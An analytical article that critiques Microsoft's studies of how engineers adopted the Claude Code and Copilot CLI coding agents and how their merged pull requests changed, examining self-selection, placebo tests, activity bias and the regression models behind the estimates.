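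LeadDev's *AI-coding agents spread through peer pressure, not mandates* (2026) went further than the study by claiming that the biggest predictor of trying the tools wasn't a mandate, a training course or a polished demo. The researchers didn't measure any of those, so they couldn't have compared them with colleagues' use. They also say that the result for managers could reflect "implicit or explicit directives". The Verge reported in January that Microsoft had asked a whole division to install Claude Code. In the earlier Copilot trial, sign-ups jumped after two reminder emails, which suggests that messages from above do matter.

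The psychologist Cat Hicks told LeadDev that engineers who see everyone taking up a tool might feel that it's safe to learn, or might fear looking foolish in front of the boss if they don't use it too. She said the adoption figures would look the same in the short term either way. Daniel Russo, who researches software engineering at Aalborg University, said, "Trying is social; staying is about fit." Fit may well matter, but the +66% for skip-level peers suggests that colleagues also influenced whether engineers kept using the tool, or at least that whatever led a group to start using it also led the group to continue.

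### An experiment that would settle it

A company could measure influence directly by changing how many of an engineer's colleagues use the tool while leaving the engineer alone. *Peer Encouragement Designs in Causal Inference with Partial Interference* (2016) describes a design for cases like this, where researchers can encourage a behavior but can't force it.

Microsoft could take several hundred skip-level groups in which few people used Copilot CLI and randomly choose half of them. In each chosen group, it would privately offer training and practice time to a random third of the engineers and nothing to the rest. The researchers would then compare the engineers who weren't offered training in those groups with engineers in the other half. Because the groups would be chosen at random, keen engineers, directors who push the tool and suitable code should be about equally common in both halves.

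Suppose the training raised the share of users in a group from 5% to 30%. If the +216% came entirely from colleagues' influence, the untrained engineers in that group should start using the tool at about three times the usual weekly rate. If they started no faster than engineers in the other groups, the association must have come from similarity or shared causes. Following everyone for several months would also show whether having colleagues who use the tool helps people keep using it.

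Two more sets of groups would test the claims about visibility and mandates. In one, the trained engineers would also demonstrate the tool at team meetings. In the other, nobody would get training, but the senior manager would tell everyone to try it. The company would have to track code reviews between groups, since a trained engineer might influence a reviewer in a control group.

Microsoft could run an easier check with records it already has. Shalizi and Thomas describe a method that compares a person's friends with someone who is equally similar to that person but can't influence them. Any apparent influence from that someone must be due to similarity. At Microsoft, the comparison could use former teammates who now work elsewhere in the company, although some of them will have stayed in touch. If former teammates' use of Copilot CLI predicted an engineer's first use nearly as well as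 current teammates' use did, similarity would explain most of the result.

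## How much did adopters' merged pull requests rise?

Engineers who used Claude Code or Copilot CLI in the first week of the rollout later merged about 24% more pull requests than a statistical forecast predicted. The forecast drew on their past output and the output of engineers who never used either tool. The rise is well outside the forecast's margin of error. It is less certain how much of the rise the tools caused, because the engineers chose whether to start using the tools, and the researchers' main check could have missed a bias of 8% or 9%.

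### How the forecast works

The researchers used CausalImpact, a free software package from Google. Brodersen, Gallusser and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *Inferring causal impact using Bayesian structural time-series models* to measure the effect of an event such as an advertising campaign when nobody has run an experiment. The method forecasts what would have happened without the campaign and compares that with what did happen.

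At Microsoft, the analysis went like this:

1. For every day from 1 October 2024, the researchers calculated how many pull requests the average adopter merged.
2. They took a sample of engineers who create pull requests but never used either tool, split it at random into ten groups, and calculated the same daily average for each group.
3. From the 461 days up to 4 January 2026, the model estimated how the adopters' average moves with the other ten.
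4. For each of the 115 days from 5 January to 29 April, the model forecast the adopters' average from what the ten groups did that day.
5. The gap between the forecast and the adopters' actual average is the estimated effect.

In its simplest form, the model is:

$$y_t = \mu_t + \sum_{j=1}^{10} \beta_j x_{j,t} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \mu_{t+1} = \mu_t + \eta_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the adopters' average on day $t$, and $x_{j,t}$ is the average of control group $j$ on the same day. The weights $\beta_j$ describe how closely the adopters' output follows each group's. The level $\mu_t$ covers whatever the control groups don't explain and can drift by a small random step $\eta_t$ each day. The term $\varepsilon_t$ is daily noise. The package allows any weight to be zero, tries many combinations of control groups and averages over them.

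Here is an example with invented numbers. Before the rollout, non-users merge 0.50 pull requests per person per day, and future adopters merge 0.60. In a holiday week, those rates fall to 0.25 and 0.30. In both cases, adopters merge 1.2 times as many as non-users. After the rollout, non-users average 0.55, so the forecast for adopters is 1.2 times 0.55, or 0.66. Adopters actually merge 0.80, which is 21% more than forecast.

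A before-and-after comparison of the adopters alone would have put the rise at 33%, but that figure includes the effect of a busier spring, which the non-users had too. The adopters had always merged more pull requests than the non-users, so comparing the two groups only after the rollout would have overstated the rise at 45%.

The package also simulates 1,000 forecasts by default, each with slightly different weights and drift. If 95% of them fell between 0.61 and 0.71 in this example, the interval for the rise would be 13% to 31%. The drift adds up daily, so the forecasts spread out over time, and an estimate for April is less certain than one for January.

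### Who was in the comparison

The early adopters were engineers with any activity in Claude Code or Copilot CLI between 5 and 11 January, even if they never used the tool again. The 24% rise is therefore an average over people who used an agent every day until April and people who stopped after one session. If many stopped, the gain among those who continued was probably larger.

The researchers compared only adopters and non-users who had merged at least two pull requests in a four-week window before the rollout. They then removed engineers whose earlier pull-request counts were in the lowest or highest 5%, because these extremes made the estimates unstable. They say the estimate is "directionally unchanged" without this trimming, which means it was still a rise but doesn't show how large.

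The paper is inconsistent about whether the adopters include people who used both tools. The text includes them, but the caption of the figure that plots the result refers to "single-tool adopters". The text is probably right, because it defines the group explicitly and the researchers discuss excluding users of both tools only for their comparison of Claude Code with Copilot CLI. If the caption is right, the 24% leaves out people who tried both tools, who may have been among the keenest users.

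### The results by month

| Period | Days | Rise over the forecast | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January to 29 April | 115 | +24.0% | [+14.5%, +33.7%] |
| February | 28 | +29.4% | [+17.7%, +44.4%] |
| March and April | 60 | +20.0% | [+7.4%, +35.9%] |

With the average increase, an engineer who would have merged 10 pull requests in a month would have merged between 12 and 13. Under the model, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 0.1% of the time. If the forecast stayed at a similar level throughout, the overall figure also implies a rise of about 27% for January.

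Murphy-Hill and colleagues conclude that the gain lasted, with "no statistically distinguishable decay" between February and the following two months. They base this on the intervals for the two periods, which overlap widely and both exclude zero. They contrast this with an earlier study of the AI code editor Cursor, in which the gain had disappeared by the third month.

The figures show that the gain hadn't vanished by March and April, but not that it held steady. The central estimate fell by about a third, and the data are compatible with a much steeper fall or with none. If the errors in the two estimates were independent, the change could be anything from a fall of 29 percentage points to a rise of 10. The errors are probably related, since both estimates come from the same drifting forecast, so the true range may be narrower. The researchers could have calculated that range directly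 from their simulated forecasts. Checking whether the two intervals overlap is a poor substitute, because estimates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap.

A two-month average can also hide a trend. A gain that fell steadily from 30% at the start of March to 10% at the end of April would average 20%.

Gains often fade because casual users join the keen early ones and pull the average down. That could not happen here, because the researchers fixed the group of adopters in the first week. They also argue that their result avoids this problem, but they credit their within-person design, and the monthly figures come from the forecast instead.

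The tools also changed during those months, so a steady gain could reflect fading enthusiasm offset by better software. Public GitHub projects provide some evidence of this. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed developers who took up Claude Code within three weeks of its release. These developers' gain in commits (saved sets of code changes) declined and then levelled off over several months, but rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025. A company that never updated its coding agent might see the gain fade more than Microsoft did.

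### Adopters chose themselves

In one test, CausalImpact's estimates came close to the result of a real experiment. Brodersen and colleagues applied it to an advertising campaign that had run in 95 of 190 US regions, picked at random. CausalImpact estimated that the ads brought in 88,400 extra clicks, while a conventional analysis of the experiment gave 84,700. When the researchers replaced the data from the other 95 regions with general search trends as controls, CausalImpact's estimate was 85,900.

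But the regions that saw the ads in that test were chosen at random, so there was no reason to think they were heading for a busy month anyway. Microsoft's engineers chose for themselves whether to use the tools. Someone who starts a big new project in January has a good reason to try a coding agent that week, and would merge more code in the following months with or without it. The model's estimate of the tool's effect would include the whole increase. Brodersen and colleagues warn about this problem and say their approach avoids it when one can assume the treatment was assigned at random.

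Microsoft's 461 days of history make the forecast more precise but don't remove the problem, because the data don't show who was about to start a big project. Ferman and Pinto (2019) proved in *Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Pre-Treatment Fit* that forecasts built from untreated groups generally give biased estimates when the treatment goes to people who differ in ways the data don't capture and the fit before the treatment is imperfect. This bias remains even with an unlimited number of earlier days.

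Demirer and colleagues tried to measure how large this kind of bias might be. They expected developers to adopt tools during busy spells, so they looked at two products that contain no AI: GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, and Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on different computers. They compared people who took up each product with developers who had been similarly active a year earlier. In both cases, the adopters' commits rose sharply at first and fell back within about five weeks. In the long run, GitHub Pro users had no clear gain, while Docker users had a gain of 23%.

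The quick fall suggests that any short burst of activity among Microsoft's early adopters would have ended by 1 March, eight weeks after the rollout began. The model still shows a 20% gain for March and April, so 20% is a better estimate of the lasting effect than 24%.

Demirer and colleagues treat the 23% for Docker as an upper bound on the bias, because Docker may really make developers more productive. A bias that large would still leave most of their own 109% estimate for coding agents that work alongside the developer, but it could account for roughly all of the Microsoft estimate. The bias at Microsoft is probably a good deal smaller than 23%, though. Many of the developers in the GitHub data write code only now and then, so a new project can multiply their output, while a Microsoft engineer who merges code every week has less room for such a jump.

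*Event-Time Confounding Under Bursty Human Dynamics* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) shows how a burst of activity can be mistaken for the effect of using a chatbot. People who ask a chatbot something while browsing the web run more Google searches than usual in the next half hour. But 76% of that increase also appeared after moments when the same people were browsing just as busily and hadn't asked a chatbot anything. The usual remedy is to compare people with others who were about as active over the past 30 days, and it left most of the false effect in place. The 76% can't be applied to Microsoft's estimate, which covers months, whereas a spell of browsing lasts minutes. But the remedy would probably be weak there too, since two engineers with the same record for 2025 could be in very different situations on 5 January.

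Self-selection can even make a gain look like a loss, or the reverse. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) made four comparisons on Twitter between estimates based on users' own choices and the results of matching randomised experiments. In three of the four, the estimates had the wrong sign. Only a very large bias could reverse a 24% gain, and merging code at work is very different from using Twitter, but without an experiment nobody can be sure how large the bias is.

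### Some "adopters" may have been users already

In the adoption study, the researchers excluded anyone who had used Copilot CLI before 5 January. They don't say that they did the same here, though both tools had reached some Microsoft engineers by December.

This could matter a lot because of how the researchers picked the group. An engineer who had used an agent daily since November would almost certainly have used it between 5 and 11 January too, but one who first tried an agent between January and April would be in the group only if they started that week. Without an exclusion, the group would contain nearly all the regular users from before the rollout and only a small share of the people who took up the tools because of it.

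If the tools had already raised the earlier users' output by the end of December, the baseline would include that increase and the 24% estimate would be too low. The estimate would also partly reflect whatever changed for these users in January, such as a better AI model or a new project, and not just the effect of starting to use an agent.

Even if everyone in the group was new to the tools, people who start in the first week are unusual. They may be quick to learn new software, or have work that suits an agent. A company that persuades its last reluctant engineers to start shouldn't expect them to merge 24% more pull requests.

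### Engineers who never started

The researchers defined the controls as people who never used either tool, which they could only know from what those people did after the rollout. *Prediction under interventions* (2023), a paper on medical statistics, calls this "selection based on the future". In its simulations, low-risk patients were less likely to start treatment, so those who never started it did not represent all patients.

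An engineer who left Microsoft in February, went on long leave or moved to a job with less coding had only a few weeks to try an agent. Such people are more likely to end up in the never-used group, and their merged pull requests fall for reasons unrelated to AI. This lowers the forecast for the adopters and makes their gain look bigger than it is.

In the invented example above, suppose a tenth of the non-users stop merging code in early January and the researchers count them as zeros. The non-users' average drops from 0.55 to 0.495, and the forecast for adopters drops from 0.66 to 0.594. The adopters still merge 0.80, so the estimated gain rises from 21% to 35%.

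This could explain the whole 24% only if the controls' output were 19% lower than a fair comparison group's. That seems too large a drop for four months of departures and job changes, but a few percent is plausible. The size of the drop also depends on how the researchers handled people who left, which they don't explain. If they removed leavers from the average on their last day, only long leave and changes of role could lower it.

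Splitting the controls into ten groups doesn't help with this. CausalImpact works best when the control series differ from each other, because the model can then give more weight to those that resemble the treated group. These ten groups are random slices of one sample, so their mix of people differs only by chance. If the researchers had grouped the controls by division or seniority instead, the model could have given more weight to the groups whose work was most like the adopters'.

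That would also have helped separate the tools' effect from the effect of an event that affects only the adopters, which the researchers acknowledge their method can't do. If CoreAI, which had tested Claude Code before the rollout, supplied a large share of the early adopters and had a big product to ship that spring, the extra pull requests for that product would look like a gain from the tools.

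Google's *An R package for causal inference using Bayesian structural time-series models*, the guide to the software, adds the condition that the event must not affect the controls. At Microsoft, adoption of the tools may have affected the non-users. If adopters opened more pull requests, non-users may have spent more time reviewing them and less time writing code, which would make the gain look too big. Adopters also told the researchers they were using agents to write documentation and build tools for other people. If this helped non-users merge more pull requests, the gain would look too small.

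Other researchers have chosen their controls differently. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* uses the previous year's records of developers who never adopted, partly out of concern that non-adopters from the same year would be less active people. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) compares 5,000 developers who started using Claude Code in the middle of 2025 with 5,000 who started later, using the later group only for the months before they started. Microsoft could similarly use engineers who first opened an agent in April as controls for January to March. All of them would be interested enough to try one eventually, and still at the company in April. This could bias the result in the other direction, since the early adopters would include some people who left in the meantime, but if both kinds of control gave about the same answer, the 24% would be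 much more believable.

### What the placebo test could miss

The researchers' main defence is a placebo test. They re-ran the analysis as if the rollout had happened on 6 October 2025, three months before it did. A good model should show no effect from this false date. The estimated change was −1.1% [−10.6%, +8.6%], which the researchers count as a pass.

The result suggests that the future adopters weren't already pulling far ahead of the non-users in the autumn. It also slightly eases the worry about earlier users, because if much of the group had taken up the tools in October or November and gained 24%, their output should have risen above the forecast.

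However, the interval runs to +8.6%, so the test can't rule out that the adopters were drifting ahead by 8%. With an interval this wide, the test would be likely to detect a false gain only if it reached nearly 10%. If the 24% included a bias of 8.6%, the real gain would be about 14%. With the same bias, the lower end of the main interval would still leave a gain of about 5%.

Economists have found that passing such tests is weaker evidence than it seems. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a review of a related family of methods, points out that these tests assume the comparison is fair and reject that assumption only on strong evidence. In simulations it cites, based on papers in three leading economics journals, trends that a test would catch only half the time often produced a bias as large as the papers' estimated effects. Simulations in *Beyond the Illusion of Power*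 (2026) show that passing gives the least protection against small divergences, which are also the easiest to miss. When a test misses a real divergence, random noise has often hidden it, and the same noise then distorts the main estimate.

A bigger limitation is that the test can detect only bias that already existed in the autumn. It can't detect the effects of a project that began in January, a product deadline in March, or non-users leaving or changing jobs in the spring. The researchers required everyone to have merged code shortly before the rollout, so people who would leave in February were still merging code during the placebo period.

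The test also covers the wrong time of year. The 461 days of history include only one spring, in 2025. If the adopters' teams always merge more code than others between January and April, the model had little data from which to estimate that difference, and a test that starts in October wouldn't reveal the problem.

The researchers could check for this with the data they have, by rerunning the model as if the rollout had taken place on 6 January 2025. It would have only 97 days of history to learn from, so the interval would probably be wider. But if the same engineers had also beaten their forecast by 10% in spring 2025, before Microsoft offered them either tool, a large part of the 24% would be seasonal.

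To test the effect of selection, the researchers could follow Demirer and colleagues and repeat the procedure with a tool unrelated to AI. They would compare engineers who used the tool in a given week with controls who didn't use it for the next four months, and measure the apparent gain in merged pull requests.

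## Do engineers merge more in weeks of heavier use, and who gains most?

The same engineer merged about 15% more pull requests in a week with three days of agent use than in a week with none, and about 50% more in a week with five or more. These figures probably overstate what the agents contributed, because an engineer who codes on more days has more chances both to use an agent and to finish a pull request. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026), a study of Copilot in the editor, measured working time and still found a gain of about 40%, though its controls also have gaps. With command-line agents, the percentage gains were largest among junior engineers, senior managers, and people with very short or very long tenure.

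### Comparing engineers with themselves

The 24% estimate assumes that people who never used the tools are a fair guide to people who did. For their second method, Murphy-Hill and colleagues dropped the non-users and compared each person's weeks of use with their weeks without it. The sample was everyone who used Claude Code or Copilot CLI at least once between 5 January and 29 April, including engineers who started in March and those who used both tools. The limits on earlier pull-request counts were the same as for the forecast.

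They fitted a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts:

$$\log \mathrm{E}[\mathrm{PR}_{i,w}] = \alpha_i + \tau_w + \sum_{k=1}^{4}\beta_k\,\mathbf{1}[d_{i,w}=k] + \beta_{5+}\,\mathbf{1}[d_{i,w}\ge 5]$$

Here $\mathrm{E}[\mathrm{PR}_{i,w}]$ is the expected number of merged pull requests for engineer $i$ in week $w$, and $d_{i,w}$ is the number of days that week on which the engineer used an agent. Each $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so $\beta_3$ is the only $\beta$ that applies in a week with three days of use, and none applies in a week without use. The constant $\alpha_i$ is specific to the engineer, and $\tau_w$ is specific to the calendar week.

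The model works with logarithms, so its effects multiply. Suppose an engineer normally merges 2 pull requests a week, and a holiday week halves everyone's output. The model then predicts 1 merge for this engineer that week without an agent, and 1.15 with three days of agent use.

The engineer constant removes any lasting difference between engineers. Skilled engineers may both merge more and use agents more, but this can't affect the estimate, because the model never compares a skilled engineer with a less skilled one. As in the model of who tried Copilot CLI, the week constant removes whatever affects the whole company at once.

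The constants don't remove changes that affect only one engineer or one team, whether these happen from week to week or more slowly. The researchers say the engineer constant covers role, team and type of project, but that is true only while these stay the same. The history behind this analysis goes back to October 2024, and many engineers will have changed teams or been promoted since then. If someone moved to a faster-moving product in December and started using an agent in January, the model can't separate the effects of the two changes.

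The researchers report that engineers merged 15.0% more in weeks with three days of use and 50.1% more in weeks with five or more. They don't give figures for other levels of use, but they say the gain rises at every step, so it must be below 15.0% at one or two days and between 15.0% and 50.1% at four.

Merged pull requests rise much more steeply after the third day of use in a week. Each of the first three days is associated with just under 5% more merged pull requests on average, and each of the next two with about 14% more. Parallel work might explain this. One survey respondent wrote, "I can be working on multiple things at once", and an engineer may have to reorganise a whole week around agents before that pays off. But the same pattern would appear if weeks with five days of use are simply weeks without leave, training days or long meetings.

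### A tool that does nothing could produce the same curve

In an example with invented numbers, an engineer merges 0.6 pull requests per day of coding, with or without the agent. The engineer codes on an average of 3⅓ days in weeks without agent use, because some of those weeks went to planning, travel or vacation. The average is a little over 3.8 days in weeks with three days of agent use, and 5 days in weeks with five. The engineer therefore merges an average of 2.0, 2.3 and 3.0 pull requests a week, respectively. Compared with weeks without agent use, merges rise by 15% at three days of use and 50% at five, the same as in the study.

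An average of 3⅓ coding days a week is plausible. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that developers at a mid-sized software company opened a pull request, committed code or wrote a review on 14.1 days a month in early 2025, or a little over three days a week.

Vacation alone could account for much of the apparent gain. An engineer on leave uses no agent and opens no pull requests, so each week of leave lowers the average for weeks without use. If one in eight weeks without use were leave, an ordinary working week would have 14% more pull requests than that average. The week constants help adjust for Christmas, when most people are away, but not for one engineer's trip in March. Murphy-Hill and colleagues do not report controlling for hours worked or excluding weeks on leave.

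The top category includes weeks with six or seven days of use, when the engineer was working at the weekend, which people tend to do when something has to ship.

*Here, There, and Everywhere* (Lewis, Rao and Reiley, 2011) named the general problem "activity bias", in which a busy spell raises several activities at once. Its three controlled experiments showed that ordinary usage data often lead to the wrong conclusion about whether an online advertisement worked.

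The bias can be very large when researchers measure use and output in the same week. In Demirer and colleagues' tests of coding products without AI, developers' commits in the first week of a GitHub Pro subscription were 137% above their earlier level, compared with similarly active developers, and 413% above it for Docker. A subscription with no AI features is unlikely to more than double anyone's output in a week. Such jumps would be much smaller at Microsoft, where engineers code more regularly.

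Having more pull requests to finish can also lead engineers to use the tools more. An engineer with four small features to finish will probably use an agent on more days than one with a single feature.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues call the result "an association, not a cause", because weeks of heavy use may contain easier work. They add that the study by Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, who is an author of both, still found gains after controlling for effort, and that this eases the concern "somewhat".

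### A Microsoft study that measured working time

Heilman and colleagues followed 16,223 software engineers in Microsoft's Cloud+AI organization for 43 weeks, from 23 February to 21 December 2025. They studied only GitHub Copilot in the editor, not Copilot CLI. They argue that a randomised trial was impractical because nearly everyone already had Copilot, and taking it away would have disrupted people's work and sent them to other tools. That argument didn't apply to command-line agents at first, because in December 2025 Microsoft was still choosing who would get Claude Code and could have chosen some of them by lottery.

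The model has the same structure as the one for command-line agents, with a constant for each engineer and one for each week. But the study differs in three ways that matter here.

The researchers measured how much engineers used Copilot each week, rather than how many days they used it. They added up three kinds of interaction: suggestions Copilot made, suggestions the engineer accepted and prompts the engineer sent. About a third of the weeks had no interactions. The researchers split the rest into three groups of nearly equal size: low use (1 to 41 interactions), moderate use (42 to 164) and high use (165 or more).

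The researchers also dropped every week in which an engineer was active on a computer for less than 10 hours, which removed most vacations. They kept weeks in which an engineer worked but didn't code.

Finally, the researchers used Microsoft's activity records to control for the hours each engineer spent in a code editor and in a web browser. Their model estimates how output varies with those hours, and whether engineers completed more pull requests in weeks of heavier Copilot use when the hours were the same.

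Engineers completed 21% more pull requests in weeks of low use than in weeks when they didn't use the tools, 39% more in weeks of moderate use and 41% more in weeks of high use. The standard errors were all less than 2 percentage points.

Heilman and colleagues say these figures may be too low. If Copilot lets an engineer finish a task in four hours instead of six, a model that holds coding hours constant leaves out the two hours saved. The estimate covers only the extra output per hour. It would be a lower limit on the total effect if the model adjusted for coding hours correctly and engineers didn't spend the saved time on things other than pull requests.

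However, a weakness of the control for hours is that the model assumes every extra hour in the editor multiplies expected output by the same amount, about 1.02. Ten extra hours therefore add 23%, whether they take the engineer from 0 to 10 hours or from 20 to 30. But the researchers' own plot of average output against coding hours flattens as hours rise, so the first ten hours should make a much bigger proportional difference than the third ten.

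This matters because an engineer who doesn't open an editor all week can't use Copilot in it, so all the weeks without coding are in the no-use group. If engineers complete, say, 60% more pull requests in a week with ten hours of coding than in a week with none, the model can attribute only 23% of that to the hours, and it attributes much of the rest to Copilot.

The result for low use adds to the suspicion that the gain attributed to Copilot reflects engineers coding more in the weeks they use it. The low group includes weeks with only a few dozen suggestions, many of which the engineer may have ignored, and it would be surprising if so little help raised a week's output by 21%. Sorting the hours into bands, or leaving out weeks without coding, would show how much this affects the estimate.

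### Seven checks

Heilman and colleagues ran seven checks, each aimed at a different way the result could mislead.

| Possible problem | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers use more AI of every kind in energetic weeks | Replaced GitHub Copilot use with days of Copilot use in Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Teams and Outlook | Close to zero, and about +3% at high use |
| A deadline raises the whole team's output | Replaced the engineer's pull requests with those of teammates | +1% to +2% |
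| Engineers write more code but review less | Replaced pull requests with reviews given | Reviews rose too |
| Good spells last several weeks | Added Copilot use in the week before or the week after | Near zero for the week before, slightly negative for the week after |
| Engineers split work into smaller pieces | Counted pull requests by number of files | +11%, +47% and +70% for pull requests with seven or more files |
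| Engineers do easier work | Set aside pull requests with only configuration or documentation files | +21%, +51% and +58% for the others |
| The result depends on the measure of use | Counted days of use instead of interactions | +54% at four or more days |

The check on teammates is the most convincing. If a release deadline made everyone on a team work harder, an engineer's teammates should also have completed more pull requests in that engineer's heavy Copilot weeks, but they completed barely more than usual. The check can't detect pressure on one person, though. An engineer who has to finish a feature by Friday may use Copilot heavily and complete several pull requests while everyone else has an ordinary week.

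The check with Word and Outlook is useful because it also counts days, and people have to be at work to use those programs. If days at work explained everything, this count should have predicted pull requests too. However, a week of heavy Copilot use in Word and Teams is probably full of documents and meetings, which leaves less time to code. The extra days at work and the lost coding time could cancel out and produce the same flat result.

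Engineers also did more reviews in weeks of heavier Copilot use, so it seems they hadn't merely moved time from reviewing to writing. But the researchers begin their paper by asking whether heavy Copilot weeks are "just busy weeks in which more of everything gets done", and one would expect both pull requests and reviews to rise in busy weeks. The data fit that explanation, but they also fit one in which Copilot saved engineers coding time that they then spent on reviews.

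The results by size make it unlikely that engineers were just splitting the same work into more pieces. They do less to rule out busy weeks as the explanation, because a change that touches seven or more files usually takes a lot of coding, so an engineer is likely to submit it in a busy week.

In the timing check, last week's Copilot use barely helps predict this week's output once the model accounts for this week's use. This counts against the idea that long productive spells raise both use and output. A single good week could still raise both, which is the more obvious concern when the model compares one week with another.

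The last check matters most for the command-line study, which also counts days. Heilman and colleagues describe days of use as "largely a proxy for days spent coding". When they switched to days, the top figure rose from 41% to 54%, even though they still controlled for hours. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the categories differ, but we would expect a rise if days of use partly measure days of work.

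The researchers accept that these results don't prove Copilot caused the gain. They say they can't rule out easier tasks or bursts of motivation as explanations, and that only a randomised experiment could settle the question.

### What this means for command-line agents

The checks also make some explanations less likely for command-line agents. If team deadlines explained little of the pattern in 2025, they probably don't explain most of it in 2026, because both studies cover Microsoft engineers and compare each engineer with themselves across weeks. It is harder to rule out that engineers are splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since this is easier with an agent that can open a pull request by itself than with a tool that suggests lines of code.

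Differences in days worked could still explain some of the result. The 2025 study found a large gain after dropping weeks of leave and controlling for hours, but that doesn't show how much of the 50.1% would remain after the same adjustments. Heilman and colleagues also describe the flattening of their curve at high use as a sign of a real effect, because a steady rise would be harder to distinguish from a simple link with effort, but the curve for command-line agents gets steeper.

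The 2026 model also has no term for Copilot in the editor, although almost all these engineers had it. If engineers use both tools more in weeks when they code a lot, the estimate for the command-line agent includes some of the gain from Copilot in the editor. If they switch from one to the other, the estimate understates the agent's own effect.

A study by He and colleagues examines working days more directly, with tools closer to those in the Microsoft study. The technology chief of the company they studied had asked engineers to double their merged pull requests. The estimates come from 564 of its developers, of whom 451 took up Cursor or Claude Code and 113 had no recorded use of either. The researchers split each developer's monthly output into active days and pull requests per active day. Extra active days accounted for about a third of the rise in output when developers started using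 AI, and about a fifth of the total rise by April 2026. Both shares are upper limits, because an extra pull request can itself make a day count as active.

So agents seem to go with more output per day as well as more days worked. But when the researchers adjusted for each calendar month, the initial rise was smaller, and extra days accounted for about half of it. They also compared months before and after developers started, so an occasional week of leave affects their results less. Microsoft compared single weeks, where the number of days worked varies more.

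As a rough illustration, if extra days explained a third of the 50.1% gain on the model's logarithmic scale, a gain of about 31% would remain. If they explained half, the remaining gain would be about 23%. The true share at Microsoft could be higher or lower.

Microsoft could test this with records it already has. The simplest test would include only weeks when an engineer worked all five weekdays, and compare weeks with five days of agent use to weeks with none. The researchers would need to measure work in the terminal as well as in the editor, because an engineer who gives an agent a task in a terminal and goes to a meeting may record very little editor time. They could also repeat the test on teammates' output.

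### Why the figures by group look higher

Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimated the gain at three days of use a week for each career stage and band of tenure. It was +21.3% [+19.6%, +23.0%] for mid-level engineers (IC4) and +21.5% [+19.9%, +23.1%] for people with 5 to 15 years at Microsoft. These groups had the smaller gains, yet both estimates are well above the 15.0% for three days of use in the whole sample.

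The difference comes from how the researchers modeled days of use. For the whole sample, they estimated a separate figure for each number of days. For the groups, they assumed that each additional day multiplies output by the same amount, which gives a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The real curve is shallow at first and steep later, so a straight line fitted to it runs too high in the middle.

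A gain of 21.3% at three days means each day of use multiplies output by about 1.067, so five days would give a gain of about 38%. The line is therefore above the separate estimate at three days (21% against 15%) and below it at five (38% against 50%). The researchers advise comparing the groups only with one another, not with the figures for the whole sample.

### Who gains most

Junior engineers and senior managers had larger percentage gains than mid-level engineers. People who were new to Microsoft and people who had been there longest gained more than those in between. The researchers corrected for the number of groups they tested by limiting the expected share of false alarms among the differences they flagged. This makes chance findings less likely, but it doesn't remove a bias that affects some groups more than others.

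Such a bias is likely for new hires, who merge more pull requests as they learn the code and the company's systems, with or without an agent. To reduce this bias, Murphy-Hill and colleagues included only people who had worked at Microsoft for at least six months when they first used a tool. They still treat the large figure for people in their first year with caution, because some may still have been settling in. They note that even half that figure would be among the largest differences between groups in the study.

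The six-month rule may help less than it seems to. It removes recent hires, but the researchers don't mention removing the early weeks of the people who remain. For example, an engineer might join in May 2025, merge one pull request a week for four months and two a week after that, and start using an agent every week in January. Their average for the weeks without an agent would be about 1.5, so the agent would appear to raise output by a third even if it had no effect. Dropping everyone's first six months of data would deal with this.

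Junior engineers who have been at the company longer may have a milder form of the same problem, since they are still getting faster. The problem is different for managers. A manager might spend two weeks in meetings, with little reason to open a coding agent, and then code for most of the third. That manager would merge much more in the week with an agent than in the weeks without one, even if the agent barely helped. The same could apply to very experienced engineers who spend much of their time on design and advice.

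Randomised trials of code completion support parts of the pattern. Cui and colleagues found that access to Copilot raised output more for junior developers, those newer to their company and those who had been less productive before. The companies assigned access at random, so busy weeks can't explain this. But the comparison includes everyone with access, whether or not they used it, and less experienced developers were more likely to take it up. Some of their larger gain may come from using the tool more rather than getting more out of it.

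He and colleagues found no clear evidence that junior staff gained more from agents than senior staff. After adoption, the gain was 27% for ordinary individual contributors, 42% for senior engineers and 39% for staff engineers, the next level up. The differences between these levels weren't statistically significant. Managers gained the most, at 86%. The researchers suggest that AI let managers who had shipped little code contribute more.

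The larger gain for managers therefore appears at two companies, while the evidence on junior engineers is mixed. A larger percentage gain is not enough reason to give managers licences first, because it can mean less additional output when the starting level is low. In Demirer and colleagues' GitHub data, the least active quarter of developers made 217% more commits after adopting agents that work alongside them, and the most active quarter made 62% more. But the first group had averaged only 0.4 commits a week and the second 20.7, so the least active developers gained roughly one commit a week and the most active gained 13.

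## Why did Copilot CLI show a larger gain than Claude Code?

Engineers who used only Copilot CLI merged 24.9% more pull requests in weeks when they used it than in weeks when they didn't. For engineers who used only Claude Code, the gain was 11.4%. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the two tools had different users, and the study can't show whether the gap came from the tools, the engineers or their work. A better AI model probably isn't the reason, because Copilot CLI seems to have run mostly on Anthropic's models too.

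### What the comparison measures

Murphy-Hill and colleagues reused their within-person model but replaced the categories for days of use with two yes-or-no terms, one for any use of Copilot CLI that week and one for any use of Claude Code. They kept only engineers who had used just one of the two tools. The estimates were +24.9% [+23.0%, +26.8%] for Copilot CLI and +11.4% [+9.4%, +13.6%] for Claude Code.

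The researchers describe Copilot CLI's gain as about 2.2 times Claude Code's, but the difference in total output is smaller. An engineer who would otherwise merge 10 pull requests would merge about 12.5 with Copilot CLI or about 11.1 with Claude Code.

Each percentage compares engineers with themselves, so it doesn't matter if one group always merges more than the other. But the difference between the percentages compares two groups of people. If agents help more with one group's work, or if its members are more likely to open an agent in a busy week, that group will show a larger gain whichever tool it uses.

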